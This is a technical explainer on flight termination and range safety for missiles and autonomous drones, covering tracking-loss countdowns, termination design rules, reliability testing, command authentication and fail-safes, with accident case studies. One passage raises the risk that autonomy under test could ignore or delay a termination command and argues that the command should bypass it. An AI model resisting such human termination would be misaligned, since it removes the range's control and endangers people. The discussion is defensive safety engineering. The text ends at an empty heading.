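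Before the flight, the team checks that the conditions assumed in the analysis still hold. In 2000, the Eastern Range in Florida compared the measured wind with preset limits and could hold a launch if the wind exceeded them. The Western Range in California recalculated the expected casualties with current wind data about two hours before launch and briefed the range commander on the results. For missiles that carry telemetry and termination equipment, Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2025) write in *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* that a failure in any part of that equipment before launch prevents the launch, and a failure during flight will probably end the flight.

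For uncrewed aircraft, the Range Commanders Council requires someone to monitor the safety limits, with the power to stop the operation if the aircraft exceeds them or the team does not follow the agreed precautions. The written plan identifies the members of the test team, and the test authority must approve them. Support staff, such as those clearing the range, must know about any unusual hazards. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) gives the agency's flight safety officer the authority to hold or abort an operation and to terminate a flight. A hold before takeoff usually causes only a delay, so an officer with doubts about the tracking or the wind has good reason to resolve them then.

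On the launch ranges that the National Research Council studied, the officer watched a map showing the vehicle's position, its planned path and the normal variation around that path. The map also showed the predicted impact point, the limit lines and features such as coastlines. A second display showed the flight from the side. The console had one button to arm the termination system and another to send the destruct command. At the Western Range, the map also had circles, updated during the flight, showing where debris would probably land.

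Some displays were designed for particular failures. A rocket that goes straight up instead of turning out to sea will eventually endanger the people around the launch site. The Western Range calculated a "red time" by which the rocket had to begin its turn, allowing for the officer's reaction time. The Eastern Range also used limit lines that moved out to sea during the flight in response to the rocket's velocity. If the rocket was not making the expected progress, the officer ended the flight before debris could pass the impact limit lines. Telescope screens like those Herbert Karsch's observers used at White Sands are now uncommon but are still on the FAA's list of possible limits.

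### When tracking data disappear

If the display goes blank, the officer does not know whether the vehicle is still flying normally. A receiver may have failed, the vehicle may already have broken up, or the fault that cut off the data may also have sent the vehicle off course. Terminating a healthy vehicle creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, but waiting too long could let a faulty one reach a protected area.

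The FAA's solution to a loss of tracking data is a countdown. Before the flight, analysts simulate the fastest ways the vehicle could fail and find the shortest time in which it could go from normal flight to a limit. If all tracking data disappear, a timer starts counting down from that time, and the flight is terminated if the data have not returned when the timer reaches zero.

Suppose the jet's predicted impact point is 30 km from the limit line when the data disappear. The countdown should be about 76 seconds, assuming that the jet cannot climb or speed up in the meantime. If the jet had been flying parallel to the line and made a 9g turn toward it, its impact point would cover the first 12 km in about 4.5 seconds and the remaining 18 km, at 250 m/s, in 72 seconds. Dividing the full 30 km by 250 m/s would give 120 seconds, which is too long because it ignores how quickly the impact point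 moves in a turn.

The countdown should also be long enough to outlast ordinary interruptions in the data. The FAA recommends making it at least as long as the time within which the data should return with 99 percent confidence. If the two requirements conflict, the operator can refine the analysis, change the limits or change the mission.

If the vehicle could no longer fly a useful mission when the data disappeared, the FAA generally calls for immediate termination, unless debris could then land on a populated area. If the planned route crosses such an area, the officer should wait until a vehicle flying normally would have passed it. The Western Range had a stricter rule for the start of a launch. It calculated an "amber time", when the rocket would first have enough energy to cross the impact limit lines, and the officer terminated the flight if tracking was not available by then.

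If tracking fails but the command link still works, the officer can send the destruct command without knowing where the vehicle is. A fail-safe circuit may terminate the flight automatically if the command link is lost.

### Judging an autonomous vehicle's turns

Most of these methods depend on knowing roughly where the vehicle is supposed to go. A rocket that leaves its planned path has almost certainly malfunctioned. But an autonomous aircraft may turn unexpectedly because of a fault or because its software has found a better approach to a target, and the two kinds of turn may look the same on the officer's display.

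Even with rockets, flying the wrong course is not always a reason to terminate the flight. The FAA gives the example of an Ariane 5, a European rocket that took off in the wrong direction on January 25, 2018. Such errors usually come from incorrect software inputs, and the rocket may otherwise be working normally. The FAA's view is that such a rocket should be allowed to continue as long as the collective risk on its actual course is within the limit for a planned mission.

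By the same reasoning, limits for autonomous aircraft should probably depend on position and energy, not on intent. Position determines how close the aircraft is to people, while energy, which depends on speed and height, determines how far it could travel after termination. A range might, for example, let the aircraft maneuver freely within an area but require it to stay lower near the edges. The officer would then have to decide only whether the aircraft had crossed a limit, not whether a turn was a mistake.

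This makes the decision clearer but not easier to make in time. The planned path on the display gives the officer early warning of a fault in a rocket, but much less warning if the aircraft is free to choose its own path. The FAA has observed that officers react more slowly when a vehicle has looked normal, which suggests that the range should allow more time for the decision. Rapid rotation may be a sign of failure in a rocket, but an aircraft practicing air combat may rotate rapidly on purpose. A rotation limit based on what the termination system can withstand would be easier to justify than one based on what looks erratic.

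Position limits can also miss a dangerous fault when people are inside the permitted area. The crew of a chase plane or a target ship may be at risk long before the vehicle nears the edge of the range, so they need protected areas of their own. Some tests deliberately fly a vehicle toward such an area and rely on the vehicle to turn away in time.

### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On November 16, 2013, a target drone struck the cruiser USS Chancellorsville during an exercise off Point Mugu, California. According to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, controllers ashore had sent the 13-foot BQM-74 directly at the ship to test its defenses against missiles, then ordered the drone to turn away, but it kept coming. It made a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire, and two sailors suffered minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost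 $30 million.

The first failure was in the control system. Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a blog post that quotes the Navy's investigation at length, reports that the system was wrongly configured, which overloaded its network with messages and made it unstable. The controllers knew it had failed or behaved abnormally several times that day, but they launched the drone anyway and did not warn the ship. Holding the launch would have prevented the accident.

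The decision step failed next. The test conductor did not call "Rogue Drone" until 17 seconds after the drone hit the ship at 13:14:00. The ship's close-in gun system had recommended firing, and the operator reported this aloud. The officer in charge of air defense heard the report but did not act.

The crew had some reason to hesitate. In earlier exercises, the ship's display had continued to show drones approaching after they had turned away, because the tracking system projected their old course forward. The crew therefore could not easily tell whether a drone had turned. A reader commenting on Navy Matters quoted the investigation's finding that the exercise script had no procedure for checking whether the drone was still inbound after its planned turn.

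A limit line around the ship would have provided that check. Another passage quoted there mentions a widespread belief in the fleet that shooting down a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would shower the ship with damaging fragments. At its top speed of 515 knots, or about 265 m/s, the drone would cover that distance in 14 seconds. To shoot it down outside that range, with the illustrative four-second budget, someone would have had to recognize the problem at least 18 seconds before impact, when the drone was nearly 5 km away. Under a rule to treat any drone still inbound at that distance as rogue, no one would have needed to interpret the display.

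Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that "false confidence in the system" had slowed recognition and action. Almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely and concentrated on targeting and data. Harris found that both the controllers and the ship's leaders had chances to prevent the accident. Neither NBC San Diego nor Navy Matters mentions an attempt to end the drone's flight with a separate termination system.

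### The Snark that flew to Brazil

The Snark was an early American cruise missile, a 48,000-pound jet designed to carry a nuclear weapon between continents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) recounts a test flight on December 5, 1956, that was meant to go from Cape Canaveral, Florida, to the area around Puerto Rico and back.

Radar soon showed the missile drifting eight miles to the right for every 100 miles it flew, and it stopped obeying steering commands. The problem was obvious by the time it reached Mayaguana, an island in the Bahamas with a tracking station. When ordered to terminate the flight, the station's range safety officer sent the destruct signals, but nothing happened. Stations further along the route also tracked the missile and failed to stop it. Staff on St. Lucia later told a visitor that four of them had lined up to take turns at the destruct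 controls. The Air Force sent fighters from Puerto Rico, but they were too late to catch it.

The missile was last seen off the coast of Venezuela, heading toward Brazil. Reports that a farmer or a group of hunters found it in Brazil decades later are hard to confirm. One report places the wreck in the state of Maranhão, about 2,800 miles from the Cape, but the magazine's estimate of the fuel on board gives a maximum range of about 2,450 miles, enough to reach Amapá, further north.

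In this case, people recognized the problem, decided to terminate and sent the command, but the destruct system on board failed to act. The Air Force's analysis found that the voltage in the missile's main electrical supply had fallen below the level needed to switch the destruct system to its emergency battery. Switching to the battery therefore depended on the supply the battery was supposed to replace. Later Snarks had a second power supply line to prevent this.

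A voltage limit might also have helped, if the officer could have terminated the flight while there was still enough power to make the switch. The FAA now requires launch operators to set such limits where a failing vehicle could disable its own termination system. To apply one, the range needs status data from the vehicle. The Snark's technicians received telemetry only until the missile dropped below the horizon. After that they had to rely on radar, which could show the missile's position but not the state of its electrical system.

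## Choosing how the flight ends and proving the system will work

When the range safety officer sends the destruct command, equipment on the vehicle must end the flight in a way that suits the vehicle's engine, wings and fuel. The Range Commanders Council's document 319 sets out what termination must achieve and gives rules for designing and testing the equipment.

### What termination must achieve

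The system must stop every engine that could carry something into a protected area, including engines on upper stages, strap-on boosters and payloads. If a booster breaks away early and could still reach people, the system must end its flight too. It must also leave an aircraft unable to glide or autorotate (descend slowly on freely turning rotors, as a helicopter can after an engine failure).

Termination must be irrevocable partly because the predicted debris area is valid only if the vehicle keeps falling. An autopilot designed to recover from a spin might otherwise pull the aircraft out of its dive and fly on.

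Termination must not detonate the propellant, since the blast could throw debris much farther than a breakup would. Some solid propellants can explode when they hit the ground, so the system must break them into pieces small enough to keep that danger acceptable. The system normally disperses liquid propellant by rupturing the tank. If the propellant is toxic, designers try to make it burn. The range may accept an engine shutdown or a parachute instead if it can tolerate the risk of an intact vehicle landing with fuel aboard.

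### Matching the means to the vehicle

Nobody can switch off a solid-fuel rocket motor once it is burning, so a missile with one usually needs a destruct charge, an explosive that cuts open the motor casing. Solid propellant needs high pressure to burn fast, so the thrust collapses when the casing splits. The standard requires a charge that can cut or penetrate at least 150 percent of the casing's thickness.

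A missile's own warhead may serve as the charge. This saves space, but a warhead built to throw fragments would probably enlarge the debris area. This option is also unavailable when the warhead is inert, as in the YFQ-44A's firing over the Mojave.

A liquid-fuel missile can use shutdown valves. The standard solution has at least one valve in each fuel and oxidizer line, and each valve must be able to stop the thrust by itself. The vehicle's engine controls may use the same valves if their circuits are electrically isolated from the termination circuits.

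A jet-sized drone can keep gliding after its engine stops, because its wings still produce lift. A jet that glides 10 meters for every meter it descends could travel 100 km from a height of 10 km. The termination system therefore has to prevent gliding as well as stop the engine, usually by driving the control surfaces to a position in which the aircraft cannot fly.

The Range Commanders Council notes that, for aircraft, using the control surfaces to end the flight may be preferable to using explosives. Ground crews do not have to work around a charge, and engineers can move the real control surfaces in every preflight test, whereas a charge can fire only once. The main weakness is that this method relies on the aircraft's own control surfaces and actuators, so a jammed actuator could both cause the emergency and prevent termination.

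A parachute softens the impact and may save the aircraft, but it also lets the wind carry the aircraft farther. Descending by parachute at 8 m/s from 3 km, an aircraft takes more than six minutes to land, and a 15 m/s wind would carry it 5.6 km. In free fall, it would land in about 25 seconds and drift less than 400 m. Parachutes are therefore better suited to aircraft that fly low over a large cleared area. In an emergency, the parachute must open at any height and speed.

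Cutting power to the motors is probably enough to end the flight of a small multirotor drone, because its short, fixed-pitch blades cannot hold it up without power. A small fixed-wing drone would glide, so it also needs a parachute or a control surface driven to its limit. An explosive charge on either would probably endanger the people handling the drone more than it protected anyone else.

### The failures that the design rules prevent

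Document 319 requires the termination system to work whatever happens to the vehicle's other systems, which guards against a power failure like the Snark's. The termination system's main power sources must be independent of the vehicle. The system may connect to other equipment for arming, sending status data or shutting down an engine, but any other connection needs specific approval.

The termination system's circuits must not contain a fuse that could blow during an errant flight. A fuse protects equipment by disconnecting it, but damage to this system is acceptable if it still ends the flight.

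No single failure may disable the system. The usual solution is two complete sets of equipment, called strings, either of which can end the flight. Each string has its own battery, cables and connectors. The standard makes an exception for passive parts such as antennas. The range may also approve a single destruct charge if separate devices can set it off from each end.

Suppose each string fails 3 times in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both strings fail together 9 times in 10,000, so the pair just meets the required reliability of 0.999. If one in 20 failures has a cause that disables both strings, such as a fire, these shared failures add about 15 per 10,000 and the pair falls short.

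Physical separation makes such shared failures less likely. Designers put the two strings as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the vehicle, and mount the components in different orientations if possible. The system must also survive long enough to work as the vehicle breaks up. On a vehicle with several stages, terminating one stage must not cut the wiring to another before the other stage's termination has begun.

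Redundancy makes inadvertent termination more likely, because a false signal in either string can end the flight. Engineers therefore look for faults that could trigger the system as well as faults that could disable it. For example, they must show that a short circuit from one bent connector pin would neither trigger the system nor disable it.

Tactical missiles and aircraft may not need physically separate strings. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the Range Commanders Council counts the operator's link as the second path. This saves weight and money, but the backup may depend on the equipment that has failed. If the autonomy under test can ignore or delay a command sent over the operator's link, the aircraft has only one dependable path. The range safety office should find out whether a termination command sent over that link bypasses the autonomy.

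Explosives also endanger the people who prepare the vehicle. A safe-and-arm device protects them by placing a barrier between the initiator and the main explosive, or by interrupting the firing power, until the system is needed. If the crew arms the system before the vehicle moves, they must have redundant ways to make it safe remotely, including at least one by cable.

The opposite danger is that a missile leaves the launcher with its termination system still in the safe position, so the crew must normally arm the system before arming the engine's ignition. For a missile whose motor ignites after release from an aircraft, an interlock must prevent ignition unless both arming devices are armed. A system that does not use explosives and poses no hazard to personnel may not need a safe-and-arm device.

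### Why testing alone cannot prove 0.999

A reliability of 0.999 means the system fails, on average, once in 1,000 times the range needs it. The 95 percent confidence requirement means that if the true reliability were below 0.999, the tests would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing results good enough to pass.

If a system has reliability R, the chance that it works n times in a row is R<sup>n</sup>, assuming that the trials are independent. To demonstrate 0.999 without a failure, the number of trials must satisfy 0.999<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so

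n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The program would need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 in total with one failure. No missile program could destroy that many vehicles to test its termination system. Ten successful trials would already be expensive, and they would show a reliability of only 0.74.

Demonstrating the 0.900 reliability that the FAA has proposed for some commercial launches would take only 29 trials without a failure, at the same confidence. The draft guidance in the Federal Register (2025) covers only single-use systems and does not address their software.

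In theory, redundancy reduces the number of trials needed. If two identical strings fail independently, the pair reaches 0.999 reliability when each string fails less than about 3.2 percent of the time, which 94 successful trials of one string would demonstrate. But those trials would not show that the strings fail independently, as the calculation assumes.

The Range Commanders Council therefore considers the reliability requirement met if the program follows the standard's rules for design, component testing and preflight testing. Engineers must also predict the system's reliability from the expected failure rates of its parts. The calculation covers at least 150 percent of the planned flight time and includes the effects of storage, transport and handling. The usual method takes failure rates from a military handbook. The cited edition dates from 1991, so its figures may fit modern electronics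 poorly.

### Testing beyond flight conditions

Engineers run acceptance tests on flight components to find manufacturing defects. They run harsher qualification tests on sample components to show that the design has a margin. The Range Commanders Council's standard qualification levels for components that fly once are as follows.

| Condition | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Temperature (electronics) | At least 24 cycles between −34°C and 71°C, compared with 8 cycles between −24°C and 61°C in acceptance tests |
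| Random vibration | Twice the acceptance level, for three times as long |
| Acceleration | Twice the highest predicted level, or the level during breakup if that is greater, for at least five minutes |
| Shock | Three shocks in each direction along three axes, at twice the predicted level or the minimum breakup shock, whichever is greater |
| Repeated operation | Five times the expected number of operations |

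These levels depend on what engineers predict the component will experience in flight. If the vehicle has flown fewer than three times in that configuration, they add 11°C to the predicted temperature extremes, 4 decibels to the vibration (about 1.6 times the level) and 4.5 decibels to the shock. They also have to measure vibration during at least three flights.

A few harsh tests can be more informative than many gentle ones, but only if the units are nearly identical. Suppose one unit survives twice the load expected in flight, and unit strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the average. At 95 percent confidence, the average strength is then at least 1.72 times the flight load, and at most about one unit in 70,000 would fail in flight. If the standard deviation is 20 percent, the average may be as low as 1.5 times the flight load, and nearly one unit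 in 20 could fail.

The standard therefore requires a component to go through qualification again if its original manufacturer moves production or stops making it for more than three years (generally one year for batteries). A second manufacturer has to qualify its own version even if the two are interchangeable. Engineers must also investigate any unit whose results differ noticeably from those of similar units, even if it passes. They must leave the test setup untouched until they have contacted the range, and they must report the anomaly within one day.

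Before the flight, the team tests the system end to end in its final configuration, using the flight batteries and simulators in place of the explosive initiators. This can reveal faults that component tests miss, such as a wrong connection between two working parts.

Relying on compliance to establish reliability still assumes that the engineers have thought of the important ways the system could fail. A design mistake is present in every unit, so making the units more alike does not help. The Snark's switch and battery might each have passed a test, because the fault lay in how one depended on the other. An end-to-end test would reveal such a fault only if someone thought to lower the main voltage during the test. Document 319 requires an analysis of single failures, including failures in software and other vehicle systems, but the result depends on which failures the analysts think of.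 A reliability figure of 0.999 reached this way is better understood as a design target backed by experience than as a measurement.

Autonomous software can also make predictions of flight conditions wrong. If a new version commands harder turns than the engineers expected, the termination system may experience more vibration or acceleration than they allowed for. The Range Commanders Council treats flight data above the predicted levels as a failure of the termination system, even if the system worked. The system's approval for later flights then lapses automatically until the range safety office accepts an analysis and a correction.

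### Changing a requirement

Tailoring starts with a technical meeting where the program describes the vehicle, the planned tests and its proposed termination system. The two sides then mark each requirement as applicable or not. For example, a jet that uses its control surfaces for termination would not need the rules on destruct charges. They keep the numbers and titles of deleted requirements so later readers can see what was removed. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page has a worked example with modified, new and inapplicable requirements. The Esrange Space Center in Sweden also follows the standard, with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

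How the program changes an applicable requirement depends on where the requirement appears and how much risk the change adds. Suppose a drone's lithium-ion termination battery may reach 45°C in flight. The main text requires the battery to withstand the predicted temperature plus a margin. The text box with the standard solution sets that margin at 10°C, so engineers would have to test the battery at 55°C. However, the battery works only up to 51°C.

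The program could propose a margin of 5.5°C and monitor the battery's temperature during the flight. The standard already allows this for one type of silver-zinc battery. If range safety staff agree that the smaller margin still satisfies the main text, the two sides rewrite the text box.

If the battery works only up to 45°C, it has no margin and does not satisfy the main text. The program could offer to cool the battery and ground the drone whenever the battery might exceed 35°C in flight. If the evidence shows that any increase in risk is insignificant, the office can certify an equivalent level of safety and put the modified requirement into the program's version of the standard.

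Now suppose the program wants to fly on hot days with the same battery and no cooling. This would significantly increase the risk, so the program needs a waiver. The original requirement stays in the document to record what the system fails to meet. The program must explain why it needs the waiver, how the termination system might perform, what would reduce the risk and when it will fix the problem. A waiver might cover three flights while the manufacturer develops a better battery. The Range Commanders Council discourages permanent waivers and requires a review of them before every flight.

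The definitions of waivers and equivalent-level-of-safety certifications do not quantify "significant", so the range safety office has to judge which one applies. Several changes that are each insignificant could also add up to a significant one. A range can guard against this by reviewing all of a program's certifications together before the first flight.

### Small and cheap drones

A termination system with two strings, separate batteries and fully qualified electronics could weigh and cost more than a small drone. Document 319 does not exempt drones below a certain size or price, but on vehicles with little space, range safety staff can approve redundant components that are not physically separated, case by case. A fail-safe circuit may also justify less demanding requirements for parts whose failure would end the flight automatically.

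The Range Commanders Council also accepts some automotive-grade electronic parts, after programs complained about the cost and scarcity of military ones. Manufacturers must provide qualification data, and engineers normally test samples from each production lot.

The June 2025 edition made only modest changes. It added rules for non-rechargeable lithium batteries, which could suit small vehicles, and relaxed the required accuracy of battery temperature monitoring from 0.25°C to 1°C. It also added protection against static electricity that builds up in flight and could damage the termination system.

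A month later, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, loosened other controls on small drones. It exempts drones of up to 55 pounds from the military's airworthiness requirements, with few exceptions. It lets colonels and officers of equivalent rank authorize tests of non-lethal autonomous small drones in controlled environments, in coordination with the installation's commander. It also requires installation commanders to remove "inappropriate range restrictions".

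The memo does not mention flight termination systems or say which restrictions are inappropriate. A range commander could reasonably argue that requiring a termination system is appropriate when it is needed to protect the public. But the memo bases acquisition officials' ratings partly on speed of delivery and calls risk avoidance the major risk, so range safety offices may face pressure to approve simpler systems.

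More companies are also gaining access to the ranges. In 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that companies could wait 12 to 18 months to test a product, according to Michigan Public's *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies*. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* announced that four U.S. ranges would open to private firms for work on drones, low-cost interceptors and other weapons. They include Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and part of Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which both appear on the cover of document 319. A small firm that needs a termination system there may have no experience with that standard, under which programs normally submit component test procedures 45 days in advance.

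That schedule is hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's plans for small drones, which include software updates within hours and nightly retraining of models. Under document 319, any change to termination software requires independent checks and new approval from the range. A program can update that quickly and still meet this requirement only if the termination system shares no software with the autonomy under test. Engineers could then retrain the autonomy overnight without changing the termination system, provided the new version kept the aircraft within the loads used to qualify that system.

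## Sending the destruct command and handling a lost link

A command destruct system acts on a radio signal, so before the flight the range has to show that the signal will reach the vehicle and decide what should happen if the signal is lost. The range also has to prevent signals meant for something else from triggering the system while the vehicle is flying normally.

### From the console to the vehicle

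*Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes the equipment that NASA and the Air Force used for uncrewed aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California. When the range safety officer operates a switch on the command panel, a controller turns the switch position into a message and an encoder prepares it for broadcast. A transmitter puts the encoded message on a radio carrier, amplifies the signal and transmits it. Another ground antenna picks up the broadcast so that range staff can check which command went out.

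On the vehicle, a coupler combines the signals from the antennas and divides them between two receivers, either of which can end the flight. The Range Commanders Council requires the coupler to isolate the two paths, so that a short circuit in one antenna or receiver does not cut off the other. The receivers must also work across a wide range of signal strengths, because the vehicle may start its flight close to the transmitter. Under the Council's standard solution, a receiver must respond to as little as 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> watts and still work at 20 milliwatts, a trillion times as much.

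The signal must be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable reception over 95 percent of an imaginary sphere around the vehicle. Twelve decibels is a factor of about 16 in power. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so a vehicle with exactly this margin at 100 km would still receive the minimum signal at 400 km. The margin must remain after engineers subtract the losses they can predict, such as those from the engine's exhaust plume and variations in the transmitter.

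The remaining 5 percent of the sphere allows for directions in which the vehicle's body blocks the antennas. If these directions were all grouped together, they would form a cone about 52 degrees wide. An aircraft that pointed this cone at the transmitter might lose the signal even at short range. The Council therefore asks designers to keep deep gaps in coverage few and narrow.

The range must maintain the 12-decibel margin along the whole "nominal trajectory", a term that suits a missile better than an aircraft whose software chooses its own path. For such an aircraft, the range would have to check the margin throughout the permitted area, including at low altitudes where hills could block the signal, and in every attitude the aircraft might take.

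### Arm, then terminate

The officer must send two commands to end a flight. The receiver accepts a terminate command only after it has recognized a valid arm command. The radio arm command is separate from arming any explosives, which the crew normally does before launch.

In older receivers, each command is a combination of tones on an FM carrier. The receiver must not produce a command when it receives any other combination, no signal, or noise within specified limits, or when someone switches it on or off. Requiring two commands in the right order makes interference or a single mistaken switch press much less likely to end the flight.

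Requiring two commands adds little delay. A standard tone receiver responds to a command within 25 milliseconds. Most ranges allow up to 250 milliseconds between the start of the command and the termination action, during which a jet at 250 m/s travels about 60 meters. However, the second command does not help if the wrong transmitter sends both correctly.

### The Global Hawk lost in 1999

Global Hawk is a large surveillance drone that flies itself at around 60,000 feet. On March 29, 1999, the second one built was on a test flight from Edwards through the neighboring range at China Lake. A team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 100 miles away, was testing a termination transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month.

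The aircraft received both the arm and destruct commands from this uninvolved range, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999). Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the aircraft rolled upside down at 400 miles per hour, surprising the crew of a chase plane, then shut down its engine and set its flaps for a spiral. It crashed inside a restricted area and hurt nobody.

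The termination system had worked as designed. In *Innovative Development*, a study for the research organization RAND, Drezner and Leonard (2002) put the loss at $45 million and attribute it to poor frequency coordination between the two ranges. The crash also destroyed the program's only integrated sensor suite. Flight International reports that the Air Force required frequency coordination only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones.

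That rule made more sense for aircraft that flew lower. An aircraft at a height of 1 km is within line of sight of transmitters up to about 130 km away, by the usual approximation for radio waves over smooth ground. At 60,000 feet (about 18 km), the distance is about 560 km, so a Global Hawk could receive commands from ranges whose staff had no reason to know it was flying.

No termination transmitter at Edwards was operating at the time, so no signal from there competed with the one from Nellis. Under the current standard, a receiver must reject an interfering signal with less than 80 percent of the intended signal's power. A stronger signal from Edwards might therefore have saved the aircraft, but it would have been an unreliable safeguard.

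The safeguard depended on one office telling another about a change of plan, and people involved in the program disagreed about who was at fault. The contractor had aborted the flight on a Friday and rescheduled it for the following Monday. The accident report said the contractor had not followed the notification procedures. Others told Drezner and Leonard that the contractor had sent the information to the right office at Edwards, but that the person who normally handled frequency coordination there was on leave that day.

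Drezner and Leonard also point out that no one, on board or on the ground, could have disregarded the command. Adding such a person would have been a poor remedy, because a pilot or program that could disregard a false command could also disregard a real one, and the range would lose its independent control. A safer remedy is to have the receiver check where a command comes from.

### Authenticated commands

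A tone command does not identify the range that sent it. Ranges can assign different tone combinations to different vehicles, but a receiver will accept the right tones from any transmitter on its frequency. Another older type of receiver used a pattern of eleven characters, which was more secure but not encrypted.

*Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) gives three reasons for developing the system: the Global Hawk loss, letters from NASA's inspector general about securing the command link, and the November 2001 loss of the Army's Strategic Target System missile. About 55 seconds after the missile left Kodiak, Alaska, the range tried to transfer control of its termination receiver from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft. A destruct action during the transfer destroyed the missile, which was flying normally and within all its limits, according to NASA's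 *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001).

The enhanced system replaces tones with encrypted digital messages. Each message identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle. It also includes extra data for correcting transmission errors and a counter that helps the receiver reject forged commands.

Identifying the vehicle might not have saved the Global Hawk, because the team at Nellis was testing commands for the same type of aircraft. A receiver that accepted messages only from Edwards, or that held a different encryption key, would have rejected the test commands. Authentication might not have saved the Army missile, since both transmitters in a planned handover are authorized to send commands.

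Authentication also creates a way for the system to fail, because a receiver with the wrong key would reject a genuine command. The range has to control the keys and receivers carefully and check before the flight that they match. NASA required headquarters to approve the test plan before even a functional test of an enhanced receiver.

NASA and its partners demonstrated the system on an AMRAAM, a medium-range air-to-air missile. They chose it because the missile program was interested in using the system, the range staff already knew the equipment, and most of the test setup existed. Engineers fitted an enhanced receiver into the missile's existing test package and connected new encoders to the transmitters on Florida's Gulf coast. The plan included a test with the missile still attached to its aircraft before the live firing, and the team checked the test package on the flight line one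 to seven days beforehand. On October 16, 2007, an aircraft fired the missile and the range terminated it.

That flight showed that the whole chain could work, from the switch on the ground to the termination of a real missile, but a single trial gave little evidence of reliability. By March 2011, Tow reported 40 ground tests and 40 flight tests without a system failure, all in support of uncrewed aircraft projects. Forty flights without a failure demonstrate a reliability of only about 0.93 at 95 percent confidence, so the case for the system rests mainly on its design and component tests, as it does for other termination equipment.

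Tone receivers are still in use. The 2025 edition of the Range Commanders Council standard dropped the sections on the eleven-character type but still covers both tone and enhanced receivers. In December 2025, Agte and colleagues wrote that current military missile systems depend on line of sight and a constant tone.

### What the fail-safe does

If the link fails, the officer cannot send any command. An onboard fail-safe circuit then produces the arm and terminate commands. This circuit is much simpler than an autonomous flight termination system because it responds only to a loss of power or signal and does not use the vehicle's position.

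The power fail-safe ends the flight when the supply voltage stays below a set level for too long. That level must be higher than the minimum voltage the termination components need, so that they still have enough power to work. For an enhanced receiver, the standard delay is between 10 and 20 milliseconds, which prevents a brief dip in voltage from destroying the vehicle. A circuit like this would probably have brought down the Snark that flew to Brazil in 1956, whose destruct system failed when its main electrical supply weakened.

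The link fail-safe activates when the receiver has not detected a particular tone or message for a set time. One valid command resets the timer in an enhanced receiver, but in a tone receiver the signal must return for at least 10 milliseconds. The Range Commanders Council says the time limit should depend on the vehicle's performance but does not prescribe a value.

A longer timer requires more room. The worst moment to lose the link is just before the officer sends the command. If the jet in the earlier example is flying toward a boundary at 250 m/s, it covers 1 km during the ordinary four-second delay. A 10-second timer could add another 2.5 km, so the range would have to move its limit line inward by that much.

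A timer that is too short could destroy a healthy aircraft during a brief loss of signal. Suppose the jet makes a 3g turn and the 52-degree cone of weak reception sweeps past the transmitter. The jet turns at just under 7 degrees per second, so it could lose the signal for almost 8 seconds. A 5-second timer would end the flight, while a 10-second timer would allow the turn. An autonomous aircraft that maneuvers unpredictably may need a longer timer, a second transmitter in a different place or better antenna coverage.

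Crews should enable the fail-safe just before the vehicle first moves or shortly afterward, because technicians may switch off the power or transmitter before then, while people are near the vehicle. If crews enable it before the vehicle moves, they must also have a way to disable it. For some vehicles, the range may need to be able to disable it by radio during the flight. Doing so during a handover between transmitters, for example, could prevent a wrongful termination, but if the new link then failed, the range would have no way to stop the vehicle.

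### Making two receivers agree

Designers can keep a false alarm in one receiver from destroying the vehicle by connecting the two receivers' fail-safe circuits, a technique called cross-strapping. Each circuit sends the other an inhibit signal while it detects no fault. If receiver A loses its signal but receiver B does not, B's inhibit signal stops A from issuing the arm and terminate commands. If both detect a fault, both inhibit signals stop and both receivers issue the commands.

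If the crew has enabled only one of the fail-safes, it can end the flight alone. The remaining fail-safe can also do so if one receiver loses power completely, because that receiver stops sending its inhibit signal and the flight then depends on the other receiver. In either case, the vehicle has less protection against a false alarm.

Cross-strapping affects only the fail-safe. The Range Commanders Council does not allow a fail-safe to block a termination command from the range, so either receiver can still carry out the officer's command by itself.

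Suppose each of two fail-safes has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false trigger during a flight. If either can end the flight alone, the chance of wrongly terminating it is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>. If both must agree and their faults are independent, the chance is 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>, about 2,000 times lower.

Much of this benefit disappears if the two receivers can fail for the same reason. In the following table, each receiver has a one in 1,000 chance of a false trigger, but the share of those triggers with a common cause varies.

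| False triggers with a shared cause | Wrongful termination if either can act | Wrongful termination if both must agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| One in 10 | 1.9 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| All | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> |

The receivers often lose the signal together because they use the same antennas and depend on the same transmitter. For example, both lose it if the aircraft flies behind a hill or the transmitter fails. Cross-strapping is therefore much better at preventing false alarms from a bad battery or receiver than from terrain. To prevent false alarms from terrain, the range has to add a transmitter, lengthen the timer or keep the aircraft higher.

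### Failing to terminate and terminating wrongly

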